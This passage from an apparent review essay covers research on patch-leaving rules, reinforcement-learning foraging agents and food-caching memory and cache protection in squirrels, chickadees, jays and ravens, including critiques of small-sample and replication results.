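An animal can forage well without calculating an average rate. Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026), in *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, simulated foragers in habitats where food turns up at random and each item found makes the next one slower to arrive. They compared two simple rules for when to leave a patch: after finding a fixed number of items, or after finding nothing for a fixed period, known as a giving-up time. They scored both against an "oracle" forager that knows how rich each patch is as soon as it gets there.

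When all patches were alike, the best counting rule yielded 99.9 per cent of the oracle's intake. This fell to 27 per cent as the patches became more varied, whereas the best giving-up time yielded about 89 per cent throughout. The giving-up time became the better rule once rich and poor patches differed from the mean by more than about 24 per cent. Counting does worse in varied habitats because a forager can work out how much is left from the number of items eaten only if it knows how many there were at the start. A long wait is then a better sign that a patch is poor.

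The score reached 95.3 per cent in a habitat of rich and poor patches when the wait the forager tolerated depended on how many items it had already found. A forager that used Bayesian inference to estimate the type of patch it was in, and how fast the patch was running down, scored 95 to 96 per cent. So a rule that doesn't explicitly represent patch types can do almost exactly as well as elaborate inference about them. The rule still has to be found, which either selection or learning could do.

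### Trained agents in the same task

RL programs allow a cleaner test of learning, because the programmer knows what reward the agent received and how heavily it discounted future reward. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022), Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues placed agents in a simulated three-dimensional world with two patches. An agent received 1/30 of a unit of reward for its first step in a patch, and the amount then decayed by about 1 per cent a step. Entering one patch immediately refilled the other. The agents sensed objects through 24 rays, each of which gave the type and distance of the object it hit and, for patches, the colour. A patch darkened as its reward fell, so the agents could see its current yield without having to work it out.

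Each agent was a neural network that learned by a model-free method and had a recurrent memory, which carries information from one step to the next. The researchers trained 12 agents for 120 million steps each, giving each agent one of four discount rates and varying the distance between patches. After training, the agents left a patch after about 122 steps on average, when the reward had fallen to roughly 30 per cent of its starting level. They stayed about 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre between patches.

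On average, the agents stayed in a patch 15.8 steps longer than Charnov's theorem predicts. But they had learned to maximise discounted return, while the theorem gives the stay that maximises the undiscounted rate of reward. Once Wispinski and colleagues included each agent's discount rate in the calculation, the average excess fell to 0.9 steps, with a standard error of 2.8. This is better evidence for the discounting explanation than the animal studies provide, because the researchers had set the discount rates themselves and could not adjust them to fit. The agents may still have collected less reward than they could have, because the comparison tests when they left patches and reveals little about how efficiently they travelled between them. The researchers calculated the average rate in the theorem from the reward each agent collected, so an agent that wandered between patches would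 have had a lower average rate and a longer "optimal" stay.

In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) gave a similar task to an agent that learns a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will receive after each action. The agent, DreamerV2, improved its policy by practising on 15-step sequences that its model generated. They compared it with two model-free agents, PPO and R2D2, which also had recurrent memories. All three agents saw part of a two-dimensional world as a 64-by-64-pixel image, again with patches that darkened as they ran out, and trained for 1.5 million steps. The patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, and for these distances the theorem gives the best time to stay in a patch as about 24 to 40 steps.

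DreamerV2 came close to the theorem's values, though it tended to stay somewhat too long. For at least three of the four distances, the theorem's value lay within a quartile of the agent's median stay. PPO stayed far too long at every distance, and its stays were longest at the distance that called for the shortest stay. It also took roundabout routes between patches. R2D2 did not learn the task.

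A cautious reading of Fonseca and colleagues' results is that a world model helps an agent learn efficient patch-leaving from less experience, which would matter a good deal to an animal that has to feed itself while it learns. The results do not support their stronger conclusion that anticipation, rather than reward maximisation alone, drives efficient patch-leaving. DreamerV2 was also maximising reward, and used its predictions to do so. The three agents differed in many ways besides the world model, and the researchers tuned none of their settings, so PPO and R2D2 may just have been poorly configured. Most importantly, Wispinski and colleagues had already trained model-free agents to leave at close to the right time, though with 80 times as many steps and in a different simulated world.

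The contribution of memory is harder to judge, because neither study trained agents without it. Wispinski and colleagues examined the memory of one agent. During a visit to a patch, the activity of some units rose until the agent left, and it rose faster on visits that ended early. Neurons in the cingulate cortex of foraging monkeys show a similar pattern, which fits a mechanism in which evidence for leaving builds up to a threshold. When travel took longer, the monkeys' neural activity rose more slowly and had to rise further before they left, but in the agent only the further rise was clear. Wispinski and colleagues accept that neither the agents nor the animals necessarily use such a mechanism.

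### Inferring the mechanism from the intake

High intake shows that a forager's behaviour suits its habitat, and it can rule out some poor rules, such as counting where patches vary widely. It reveals much less about what produced the behaviour. In Kilpatrick and El Hady's simulations, the best simple rule and the Bayesian forager finished within half a percentage point of each other. Intake did distinguish between foragers that still had to learn. A model-free learner settled at 74 to 80 per cent of the oracle's intake, about 20 points below the Bayesian forager, because it failed to find the best rule available to it. But a similarly low score could equally come from a forager with a wrong model, because the Bayesian forager lost its advantage over the simple rules when it was confident that patches ran down much more slowly or quickly than they did.

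Changing the habitat is more revealing. If travel suddenly takes longer, a forager with a fixed giving-up time keeps using a time that suited the old journeys, and in the simulations it lost more than a tenth of the attainable intake as a result. The Bayesian forager only had to revise its estimate of the average rate, because its knowledge of the patches was still correct. The devaluation experiments with rats used the same kind of change. Neither group of agents was tested this way. Wispinski and colleagues tested theirs at distances within the training range, and Fonseca and colleagues used the same four maps for training and testing, so the agents could have learned a suitable response to each distance without anything like a general rule. Cuthill and colleagues learned more about mechanism by making their starlings' journeys unpredictable, because the birds' mistakes then showed which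 journey they were relying on, which near-optimal averages could not have shown.

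## Memory for hidden food, from the 1960s to 2026

A starling using a food dispenser can see where its food comes from, but an animal that caches food has to find each spot again, usually after burying something there only once. Hiding food, remembering where it is and choosing which cache to open may have different origins. Biologists have studied hiding separately by raising animals without giving them anything to hide.

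### Burying without practice

Jacobs and Liman's squirrels could have learned to bury food by hiding it in their home cages. The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt had already tried to separate inborn from acquired behaviour by rearing squirrels and several other mammals in isolation (*Angeborenes und Erworbenes im Verhalten einiger Säuger*, 1963). *Kaspar-Hauser-Versuche*, an entry on such experiments in Lernhelfer, a German reference work for schools, describes squirrels raised alone on powdered food. When such a squirrel gets its first nut, it scrapes at the ground, puts the nut down, covers it and pushes the soil firm, exactly as an experienced squirrel would. Eibl-Eibesfeldt also saw squirrels make the covering strokes on a bare floor.

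These squirrels had never recovered a hidden item, so eating recovered food cannot have reinforced the behaviour. According to Lernhelfer, isolation harms animals and makes their development untypical. This could have explained a failure to bury the nut, but it is unlikely to have produced a complete burial with every step in the right order.

Squirrels have more to learn about opening nuts. Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1956), in *Über die ontogenetische Entwicklung der Technik des Nüsseöffnens vom Eichhörnchen*, followed 21 red squirrels as their technique developed. They turned the nut, gnawed it and tried to lever it open without learning these movements, but at first they gnawed all over the shell until it gave way somewhere. Eventually 20 of the 21 cut a groove up each of the flatter sides and split the shell in half. Four squirrels that got their first hazelnuts as adults also began clumsily and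 took three or four weeks to master splitting, so the improvement did not come from growing up alone. Eibl-Eibesfeldt thought most squirrels arrived at the same method because the grain of the shell and a shallow natural furrow guide the teeth.

The squirrels all gnawed empty or wormy nuts at first, but with experience they also learned to discard these after a brief sniff and a turn. Yet tame, experienced squirrels regularly stole glass baubles from the Christmas tree and hid them. They may have generalised from real nuts, but it is striking that they kept hiding objects that had never fed them after learning so much about what nuts contain.

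### Finding the food again

A squirrel that inherits the urge to bury nuts might find them by smell or habit, without remembering anything. The philosophers Boyle and Brown point out in *Why might animals remember?* (2024) that an animal that prefers certain places for independent reasons will tend both to cache food and to search for it there.

The squirrels that Jacobs and Liman tested after delays of up to 12 days preferred their own cache sites, and neither smell nor a favourite area could explain this. Favourite holes are also an unlikely explanation, because only nine of the 266 cache sites they used over four months were used more than once by the same squirrel. When the two nearest nuts were one at a squirrel's own site and one at another squirrel's, the squirrel took its own more often than the distances predicted, even when the other nut was nearer. Jacobs added, in Scientific American's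 *Do Squirrels Remember Where They Buried Their Nuts?*, that the squirrels collected their nuts by a different path from the one they had taken to bury them, so they were not retracing a memorised route.

Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Food & Feeding* reports that grey squirrels in one field comparison remembered caches for up to 62 days, while red squirrels seemed to have forgotten theirs after 34, though only a handful of animals took part. Nuts that a squirrel never digs up are poor evidence of forgetting. Wildlife Online gives recovery rates for grey squirrels ranging from 26 to 95 per cent. The low figure comes from years when trees dropped a great deal of seed and the squirrels presumably needed less of their stores.

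Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow that lives in the mountains of western North America, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn. The biologist Diana Tomback examined the marks that wild nutcrackers' beaks had left in earth and snow. Stanford University's *Finding Hidden Caches* reports that failed probes clustered around successful ones, and that about two in three attempts succeeded early in the year, before rodents had started to find the seeds. Random searching could not produce such a rate. In 1982 Stephen Vander Wall moved the landmarks on one side of an aviary of captive nutcrackers by 20 centimetres. On that side the birds' probes missed the seeds by about the same distance and in the same direction. Birds following the smell of the seeds would have dug in the right place.

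Black-capped chickadees are small North American birds that hide seeds in bark and moss. In 1989 David Sherry and Anthony Vaccarino removed the hippocampus, a region that people also need for remembering events, from both sides of chickadees' brains. The birds hid food and tried to recover it as often as before, but they now found it no more often than expected by chance. This suggests that hiding food and remembering where it is depend on partly different mechanisms. It also shows that a chickadee with only the inherited urge to hide food would find it again only by chance.

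### Worms, peanuts and the passing of time

In 1998 the psychologists Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether western scrub jays, which are crow-like birds, remember what they hid, where, and how long ago. Dickinson had worked on the devaluation experiments with rats, and the jay experiment also used food that loses its value.

The jays preferred waxworms (wax moth larvae) to peanuts. Clayton and Dickinson gave each jay two ice-cube trays and covered one, so that the bird could cache one kind of food in the open tray. After 120 hours the jay could cache the other kind in the other tray, and four hours later it could search both. During training, worms stored 4 hours earlier were still good, but worms stored 124 hours earlier had rotted. The peanuts stayed edible throughout. For the test, the experimenters emptied the trays so that the jays could not use smell or their first few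 finds to guide the search.

| Cached first | Cached 120 hours later | Age of worms at recovery | Age of peanuts at recovery | Tray that trained jays searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanuts | Worms | 4 hours | 124 hours | Worms |
| Worms | Peanuts | 124 hours | 4 hours | Peanuts |

For other jays, the experimenters replaced the old worms with fresh ones before each recovery in training. These birds searched for worms after both intervals. The avoidance of old worms therefore came from experience, not from an inborn rule about insects or simply from the passage of 124 hours.

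Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, stress that a jay could not know while caching how long it would be away. When it returned to recover the food, it had to combine the contents, place and age of each store. Clayton and Dickinson introduced the term episodic-like memory for this ability.

### News about crickets

In 2003, Clayton, Yu and Dickinson extended the method by letting jays store crickets, which decay, as well as peanuts. After storing both, but before they could return to them, the jays discovered that other crickets had gone bad sooner than they had learned to expect. They then avoided the stored crickets and searched for the peanuts instead.

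This is close to the devaluation test. If the jays had attached a value directly to each site, finding bad crickets at some sites would not have changed the value of cricket sites where they had not yet dug. They must have remembered what each site contained and applied what they had since learned about crickets.

It is less clear that the result requires model-based learning. A model-free learner could produce the same result if it attached values to remembered contents, such as "cricket, stored some days ago", rather than to places. One bad cricket would then lower the value of every site that the bird remembered as holding a cricket of that age. A jay that had just come to dislike crickets would also behave this way if it remembered where it had put them. Both explanations involve simpler learning from reward than Clayton and colleagues supposed, but they depend on a detailed memory that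 the reward did not create.

### Simpler accounts of the jays

Much of the later work on jays has been an attempt to explain the 1998 result more simply. The trained jays could have just gone to the tray that felt more familiar, because in both rows of the table they searched for whatever they had stored more recently. Worsfold and colleagues report that Clayton and Dickinson ruled out this explanation in a 1999 experiment. In another experiment that year, Clayton and Dickinson showed that the birds remembered what particular caches contained and were not just expressing a preference for one food.

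The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis suggested that the jays' memory for worms might fade. A jay would then remember where its favourite food was after four hours but not after five days. With only two trays, a bird that stopped going to one would search the other more. Alternatively, a jay might stop remembering where it hid worms that it expects to rot. In 2005 Selvino de Kort and colleagues tested jays with food that improved with age. These jays learned to search for worms after a long interval but not after a short one, as accurately as jays whose worms decayed, which they could hardly have done if they had forgotten the old worms.

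Worsfold and colleagues addressed the problem of the two trays by giving each jay four, two of which stayed closed until recovery and so never held its food. The jay stored pine nuts in one of the other trays and waxworms in another, in two 15-minute periods on the same day, and returned after either 4 or 76 hours. It stored both foods at nearly the same time, in an order that varied, so going to the more recent store did not help.

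Eleven jays began the experiment, but most refused to cache both foods or stopped caching altogether, and only four completed both tests.

| Measure | After 4 hours | After 76 hours |
|---|---|---|
| First search in the worm tray | 4 birds | 1 bird |
| First search in the pine-nut tray | 0 birds | 1 bird |
| First search in a tray never used for storage | 0 birds | 2 birds |
| Searches of the worm tray that hit a compartment the jay had used | 54% | 24% |
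| Searches of the pine-nut tray that hit a compartment the jay had used | 40% | 59% |

If the jays had chosen trays at random, all four would have started with the worms only once in 256 experiments. The 76-hour results are much weaker. First searches were scattered over the trays, even after four birds that had taken only the long test were added. Of the eight, three started with the pine nuts, two with the worms and three with an unused tray. Over the full 20 minutes, the jays made more searches for worms after the short delay and more for pine nuts after the long one, but the difference was well short of statistical significance. The shift in accuracy came closer, with a p-value of 0.057. Worsfold and colleagues found a significant effect when they counted only precise pokes of the beak and left out broad sweeps, but this was one of many comparisons.

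They conclude that their data increase confidence in the earlier findings. That conclusion is too strong for the long delay, where the accounts' predictions differ. Suddendorf and Corballis's explanation predicts that jays will search indiscriminately once their memory of the worms has faded, and the first searches look rather indiscriminate. But an experiment with four birds could not have settled the matter either way, and de Kort and colleagues' result remains the better evidence against the fading-memory explanation.

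Researchers also disagree about what kind of knowledge of time the jays have. The philosopher Christoph Hoerl and the psychologist Teresa McCormack argue that a simpler mechanism would suffice, in which the passage of time alters an animal's record of its food without the animal representing the caching as a past event. Boyle and Brown doubt that this explains how flexibly jays revise their expectations about decay, and are unsure whether the mechanism is really simpler. The experiments seem to establish that jays act on how old a store is, but nobody has yet devised a decisive test of whether a jay thinks of the storing as something that happened on a particular day. Brea and colleagues' 2023 neural network reproduces the jays' behaviour in many of these tasks, which at least shows that the behaviour does not require conscious recollection.

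### A separate label for each cache

A bird with hundreds of caches needs to keep its memories of them distinct. Many neurons in the hippocampus are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. Neighbouring places produce similar patterns of place-cell activity, so if a chickadee recorded its caches with place cells alone, it could easily confuse two seeds hidden a few centimetres apart.

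In 2024 Selmaan Chettih, Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues published recordings from the hippocampus of black-capped chickadees that were hiding and retrieving seeds. When a bird cached a seed, a small set of neurons fired in a brief burst, on top of the usual place-cell activity. Each cache produced a different pattern, unrelated even to those for neighbouring sites. When the bird later retrieved a seed, the pattern from when it was cached briefly reappeared. The researchers called these patterns barcodes. Boyle and Brown regard them as evidence that cache memory uses a mechanism beyond general knowledge of space.

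The barcode is an attractive way to keep similar memories distinct, much as a library gives two similar books different catalogue numbers. But recordings cannot show that a chickadee needs the barcode to remember. An experimenter would have to disrupt the pattern for one cache and show that the bird forgot that cache but remembered the others.

Ching Fang and colleagues, including Chettih and Aronov, later built a network model in which random connections between neurons generate barcodes. Strengthening the connections between active neurons once then binds a barcode to a place and to the food stored there. The model shows that the mechanism could work with one exposure, though it was designed to explain the recordings. Hannah Payne and Aronov reported in 2025 that chickadees' place cells also respond when the bird looks at a distant location. A chickadee may therefore be able to recall information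 about a site before flying there, which would save it many wasted trips.

Chickadees form barcodes while hiding food, days before they get any reward from the cache, if they get one at all. Unlike a value built up by the temporal-difference rule, a barcode can be used after one event.

### Selection in the mountains

If natural selection produced this memory, birds that remember better should leave more offspring where stored food matters most, and differences in memory should be partly heritable. Vladimir Pravosudov and his colleagues at the University of Nevada, Reno, have looked for evidence of this in mountain chickadees of the Sierra Nevada. Winters are longer and harsher at high elevations, and the group found that chickadees there cache more food, do better at spatial memory tasks and have larger hippocampi than those from lower elevations.

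To test wild birds, the researchers fitted them with small radio tags and hung up groups of eight feeders that could read the tags. Only one feeder in each group would give a particular bird food, and the researchers counted how many wrong feeders the bird tried before the right one. In 2019 Benjamin Sonnenberg and colleagues reported that young chickadees that made fewer errors were more likely to survive their first winter. The same year Carrie Branch and colleagues found that females mated to males with better spatial memory laid more eggs and raised more young. In 2022 Branch and colleagues linked differences in performance to genetic differences between the birds, and in 2024 Joseph Welklin and colleagues found that better performers also lived longer.

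Together these results make a good case for the selection claim, and they come from free-living birds, which is rare in research on animal memory. But they are correlations, so good physical condition might explain why some chickadees both learn faster and survive longer. A bird's performance might also depend partly on how it grew up.

The feeder task also differs from remembering a cache. The correct feeder stays the same and gives food on every visit, so a bird can learn to find it through ordinary reward learning. The researchers may therefore have measured how quickly chickadees learn where reward is, and selection on that ability would not necessarily be selection on memory for a single caching event. The two abilities probably overlap, since both depend heavily on the hippocampus, but the strength of selection on one is not a direct measure of its strength on the other.

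It is also too early to conclude that memory for events evolved to serve caching. Boyle and Brown note evidence of such memory in dolphins, which do not cache food, and in cuttlefish, which have no hippocampus. Caching may have favoured improvements to a memory that already had other uses.

### What good and bad recoveries teach

Under the law of effect, a chickadee that digs at a site and finds a seed should become more likely to dig there again, even though the site is now empty. Sherry reported in 1984 that chickadees avoid caches they have already emptied, so success at a site can have the opposite effect from the one that simple reinforcement predicts. Birds also cannot improve gradually through repeated reward at a site when each of thousands of sites yields food only once.

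Reward is much better suited to learning what many caches have in common. The jays learned that worms do not last by finding rotten ones, and jays that never found rotten worms did not learn this. They could also learn the reverse when worms improved with age. Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels learned to tell sound nuts from empty ones in much the same way. In each case the animal met the same relation repeatedly, and good and bad outcomes could correct its behaviour. The knowledge helped with a new cache only because the animal also remembered that cache.

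Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Coupled Control, Structured Memory, and Verifiable Action in Agentic AI*, describe squirrels' cache memories as one-shot encodings that must support later action. They add that fox squirrels, under some conditions, group their caches by species of nut, which might make the locations easier to remember. It is not known whether squirrels learn to group caches because they recover more nuts that way or inherit the tendency. An animal could learn such a pattern from reward because it applies to many caches at once.

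The memory itself depends partly on experience. In 1994 Clayton and John Krebs reported that young marsh tits, European relatives of the chickadees, developed a larger hippocampus if they had the chance to store and retrieve food. A bird may inherit a capacity that develops fully only with use. Boyle and Brown point out that people have specialised brain mechanisms for reading, although writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced them directly. A specialised mechanism in an adult chickadee therefore does not prove that selection shaped it for caching.

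Practice also doesn't have to work through reward. The marsh tits' hippocampi might have grown because the birds used their memory, because they ate the food they recovered, or both. An experimenter could separate these effects by letting young birds hide and search for food while controlling how often they found it. If birds that searched without success later remembered as well as those that found food, then finding food would have done little to develop their memory.

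## Hiding food from thieves, 2001 to 2021

Remembering a cache helps an animal only if the food is still there. Western scrub jays can remember where they saw another jay hide food, and they steal it when they can, so a jay that hides food has good reason to keep track of who was watching. As with the squirrel's tricks, though, the jay gets no extra reward when a precaution works.

### Jays that had been thieves

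In 2001 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported an experiment with 21 hand-raised scrub jays. Each jay had 15 minutes to hide waxworms in a sand-filled ice-cube tray. In some trials another jay watched from the next cage, and in others a towel blocked its view. Three hours later, out of sight of other jays, the jay that had hidden the worms got its tray back, together with an unfamiliar one, and could eat the worms or hide them again.

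In an earlier experiment, seven of the jays had watched another jay cache food and then stolen it, seven had stolen food after only hearing it being cached, and seven had watched but never had the chance to steal. The table gives the average share of recovered worms that each group hid again.

| Earlier experience | After caching in view | After caching in private |
|---|---|---|
| Watched and stole (tested in California) | 44% | 6% |
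| Watched and stole (same birds, retested in Cambridge) | 28% | 8% |
| Stole without watching | 44% | 9% |
| Watched but never stole | 10% | 6% |

The former thieves mostly chose new sites after being watched, and the small difference in the last row was not statistically significant. To check whether being watched had simply left the birds more inclined to re-cache for the rest of the day, Emery and Clayton had the jays that had both watched and stolen fill one tray in view of another bird and a second tray in private, one straight after the other. When these jays later got both trays back, they re-cached 45 per cent of the worms they recovered from the tray they had filled in view and 4 per cent of those from the tray they had filled in private. They must have kept some record that distinguished the two trays.

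The law of effect does not easily explain why past stealing mattered. Stealing had brought the jays food, which should have made them steal more, but it had not rewarded them for moving their own food. They also lost no worms in these trials. Emery and Clayton suggested that the former thieves had applied their experience of stealing to the bird that watched them. Clayton, Dally and Emery (2007), in *Social cognition by food-caching corvids*, likened the scrub jay to a natural psychologist. On this account, a jay that has been a thief expects others to steal, and understands that a bird that saw it hide food knows where the food is. Re-caching would then come close to intentional deception, because the jay would be moving the food to make the watcher's knowledge out of date.

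The evidence about stealing comes from groups of only seven birds. Emery and Clayton also tested each group separately and did not directly test whether the groups differed. The difference is large enough that it is probably real, but it is weak evidence about how one bird thinks about another.

### Learned rules

The psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli replied that the jays needed only a learned rule, such as "move food that you hid in company". A jay might learn this from losing food after other birds had watched it cache. But sceptics have to propose another rule for almost every new result. In later experiments, for instance, jays re-cached more of the food they had hidden close to an onlooker. To learn that from theft, a jay would have to remember how far each cache was from the onlooker and relate these distances to its losses.

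*After 150 years of watching* points out that both accounts start from the same experience of caching and being robbed, and that both probably involve some associative learning. That seems right, so showing that a jay learned to re-cache would not rule out mind-reading. The accounts differ mainly in what they predict for situations the bird has never met.

### A simulated bird under stress

Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012) offered a different explanation in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*. "Theory of mind" is the ability to attribute mental states, such as seeing or knowing, to others. Their simulated bird lacks this ability, and they assume it has learned only one rule beforehand, which is to cache away from other birds. It remembers where it has hidden food, found food or searched without success. These memories grow stronger with repetition and fade with time,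 and the bird tends to search where its memory of caching is strongest, with some random error.

Being watched puts the simulated bird under stress, which makes it cache more. Each time it hides a worm in front of an onlooker, it has a 60 per cent chance of digging the worm up immediately and hiding it again. This leaves it with memories of caching at sites that are now empty. At recovery, when it is alone, it searches some of these sites and finds nothing, which causes more stress. When it does find a worm, it calculates

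S = F / (F + H)

F is the total strength of the bird's memories of failed searches in that tray, and H is the total strength of its memories of successful ones. If S is above 0.6, the bird hides the worm again. If all the memories were equally strong, seven failures and three successes would give 0.7, so the bird would hide the worm again. Five of each would give 0.5, so it would not. At this stage, the bird has no memory of having been watched.

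In simulations of Emery and Clayton's experiment, the virtual birds re-cached more after being watched, and more from the watched tray when they had two trays to search. The model also reproduced a later experiment by Joanna Dally, Emery and Clayton, in which scrub jays re-cached more after a dominant bird had watched them than after a subordinate one had. The jays also seemed to re-cache more from the tray nearer the onlooker. In the model, this happens because the bird prefers to cache away from others. The near tray therefore held fewer worms, so more searches there failed, and the resulting stress made the bird move more of what it found.

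It is impressive that such a simple mechanism can produce all these patterns, but van der Vaart and colleagues had some freedom to fit the data. They matched the rate of immediate re-caching to that of real jays, and tuned the stress threshold and two memory settings to the experimental results, although the model still worked over a range of settings. They did not simulate the effect of having been a thief. To explain it, they suggest that jays usually feel safe from a neighbour in another cage, and that only jays that have stolen from a neighbour's tray know that trays can move between cages. This is possible, but the model was meant to avoid such ad hoc additions.

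Reward plays little part in this account, which explains re-caching mainly by a built-in reaction to stress and by errors in the bird's memory. If the model is right, re-caching does not depend on jays reading other birds' minds or learning that it saves food. Natural selection might still have favoured the reaction because moving food tends to protect it.

The model makes four predictions:

- Watched jays should re-cache more during the original caching session.
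- Re-caching at recovery should begin only after several failed searches.
- Jays should re-cache a larger share of what they find in emptier trays.
- Any source of stress should increase re-caching, including the loss of food when no other bird has been watching.

### What the jays did after a theft

Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, tested the last of these predictions. They first repeated the basic finding with an improved design. Eight jays hid peanut halves in the same tray in two sessions, one in view of their cage partner and one in private. The experimenters had marked the peanuts to show which session each came from. The jays later retrieved a larger share of the peanuts they had hidden in view, and re-cached more of them. In the model, stress applies to a whole tray, so it would not make a simulated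 bird treat neighbouring peanuts differently.

In the second experiment, the jays hid about 14 peanuts on average in private, and the experimenters secretly removed them all. The jays then got the emptied tray back, along with a new tray and 40 fresh peanuts. In a control condition, they got back a tray that had been in their cage when they had no food to hide, so finding it empty should not have surprised them. The jays hid about as many fresh peanuts in both conditions. They seemed to notice the theft, since they put a smaller share of the fresh peanuts in the robbed tray than in the control tray.

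Thom and Clayton's title is too strong for this second result. An experiment with eight birds could easily miss a moderate effect, and the jays were caching new food rather than moving food they had already cached. The model treats the two as the same, but its defenders could drop that assumption and keep most of the rest. Thom and Clayton also did not count how often the jays moved peanuts during the first caching session, although the model depends on it.

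The marked peanuts are a more serious problem for the model, because they suggest that a jay's memory of a cache includes whether another bird was watching. Even so, the jay may not represent what that bird knows. Discussing a different experiment, van der Vaart and colleagues suggested that an onlooker might remind a jay of the stress it had felt while making particular caches. If a jay remembered stress at individual sites, that memory could be enough to pass Thom and Clayton's test.

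Re-caching could work as functional deception, since a watcher that returned to the old site would find nothing. But none of the watchers in these experiments had the chance to return, and the evidence for intentional deception is weak. The behaviour is probably partly inherited and partly learned. If the 2001 result holds, experience of stealing affects whether a jay re-caches, but there was no reward for re-caching itself. Species also respond to different cues. Pinyon jays respond to how long an onlooker has stayed near their caches, and Clark's nutcrackers to how long it has spent stealing from them.

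### Ravens and a peephole

In all these experiments, the owner could see the watching bird while caching, so it might have been responding to the direction of that bird's head or eyes without understanding that the bird could see. *An avian perspective on simulating other minds* describes a way to avoid this problem that the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed for chimpanzees. A chimpanzee would first try on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that it could tell apart only by colour. It would then meet other chimpanzees wearing them. If it treated those in the transparent goggles as able to see, it would have to be relying on its own experience of wearing the goggles.

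Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, adapted the idea with peepholes. They gave hand-raised ravens food to cache in one of two adjoining rooms. In the baseline trials, other ravens were in the second room, and covers over the windows between the rooms were either open or closed. The caching raven could hear the others in both cases. When the covers were open, it finished its caches faster and went back less often to improve them, perhaps because handling a cache draws attention to it.

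The experimenters then taught each raven to use a peephole in one of the covers. A person on the other side called the bird, showed it cheese through the hole and hid the cheese while the raven looked through. The raven could then go into the second room and find it. One of the ten ravens seemed afraid of the peepholes and took no further part. In the test, the other nine hid food with the covers closed and one peephole open. The second room was empty apart from a hidden loudspeaker, which played raven calls and the sound of wings.

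The ravens cached much as they had when the covers were open. They finished their caches faster than in the closed-cover trials and returned to improve them less often. The design excluded several simpler explanations:

- There was no other raven in the second room, so the owner could not respond to anyone's gaze.
- The owner had never seen another raven use a peephole, so it could not have learned what such a raven does next.
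- Ravens had also called from the second room in the closed-cover trials, so the presence of calls alone does not explain the change.
- The ravens still went back to look at their caches, so the situation had not just made them generally timid.

The pattern also counts against applying the stress model to ravens, because the model predicts that a bird will cache more and make more return visits when it is watched.

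Bugnyar and colleagues did not play the recordings with the peepholes closed, or open a peephole in silence, so an open peephole might have changed the ravens' behaviour whether or not they thought another raven was behind it. But looking through the peephole in training had led to cheese, which should have made an open peephole attractive by conditioned reinforcement. That is hard to reconcile with the ravens' hurry to finish their caches. They had learned about the peephole as thieves and then used this knowledge when hiding their own food, much as the former thieves among the scrub jays may have done.

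The ravens' understanding also had limits. From one peephole, an onlooker could see only part of the caching room, but the ravens showed no statistically significant preference for caching out of view. They made on average 1.8 caches inside the visible area and 2.8 outside it. The results are good evidence that ravens have some general representation of being seen and can connect new cues with it. But representing what another bird can see falls short of representing what it will believe, and burying food quickly withholds information without creating a false belief. So even on the generous interpretation, the ravens' behaviour was not intentional deception. They had learned how the peephole works, though the tendency to guard caches from view may be inherited.

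### Eurasian jays, tested again

Clayton's laboratory at Cambridge also studied Eurasian jays. In *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) conceal caches from onlookers*, Legg and Clayton (2014) let six jays cache peanuts in two trays, one behind a transparent panel and the other behind an opaque one. The jays put a larger share of their peanuts in the tray behind the opaque panel when another jay was watching than when they were alone.

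In *Caching at a distance*, Legg, Ostojić and Clayton (2016) tested whether watched jays were simply avoiding other birds. When a dominant jay was watching, seven Eurasian jays cached almost entirely in the compartment farther from it. When they were given only powdered peanuts, which they could eat but not cache, they ate mostly from the nearer compartment. A general wish to avoid the other bird therefore does not explain where they cached.

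A third experiment tested whether jays protect their caches according to what an onlooker wants. Jays lose interest in a food after eating a lot of it, and Ostojić, Legg and colleagues (2017), in *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies in California scrub-jays*, first showed that they also steal less of it. Caching the food that an onlooker has just eaten should therefore reduce theft. The 16 jays in the caching experiment, seven of them Eurasian jays, shifted their caching towards that food. They did so even when they had not seen what the onlooker ate, so they were probably responding to its behaviour while they cached. Ostojić and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of flexible protection need not involve attributing desires to the onlooker.

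Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, tested whether jays could combine information about what an onlooker sees and what it wants. After finding no sign of this in two experiments, they tried to reproduce the earlier results. The percentages in the table are medians.

| Experiment | Prediction | Result (7 jays analysed in each) |
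|---|---|---|
| 1 | More use of the hidden tray if the onlooker still wants the food | 17% of caches in the hidden tray, against 50% if it had just eaten that food |
| 2 | More caching of the food the onlooker has just eaten, mainly when it can see the tray | No detectable difference |
| 3 (short version of the 2014 study) | More use of the hidden tray when watched | 71% when watched, 54% in private |
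| 4 (full repeat of the 2014 study) | More use of the hidden tray when watched | 50% when watched, 44% in private |
| 5 (2017 design, with and without a clear barrier) | More caching of the food the onlooker has just eaten | No detectable difference |

None of the predicted effects was statistically significant. Amodio and colleagues counted seven tests of whether jays used social cues to protect their caches, four of which had effects opposite to those predicted. The other three effects were much smaller than those in the earlier studies. An unpublished attempt to repeat the 2017 experiment had also failed.

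The 2014 result was fragile to begin with. With six birds, there are 64 ways to assign a plus or minus sign to the differences between conditions, and Legg and Clayton's test calculates how many of these give a result at least as extreme as the real one. Their p-value of 0.03 corresponds to 2 in 64. They had predicted the direction of the effect, so they could justify counting only results in that direction. Counting both directions would have given a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

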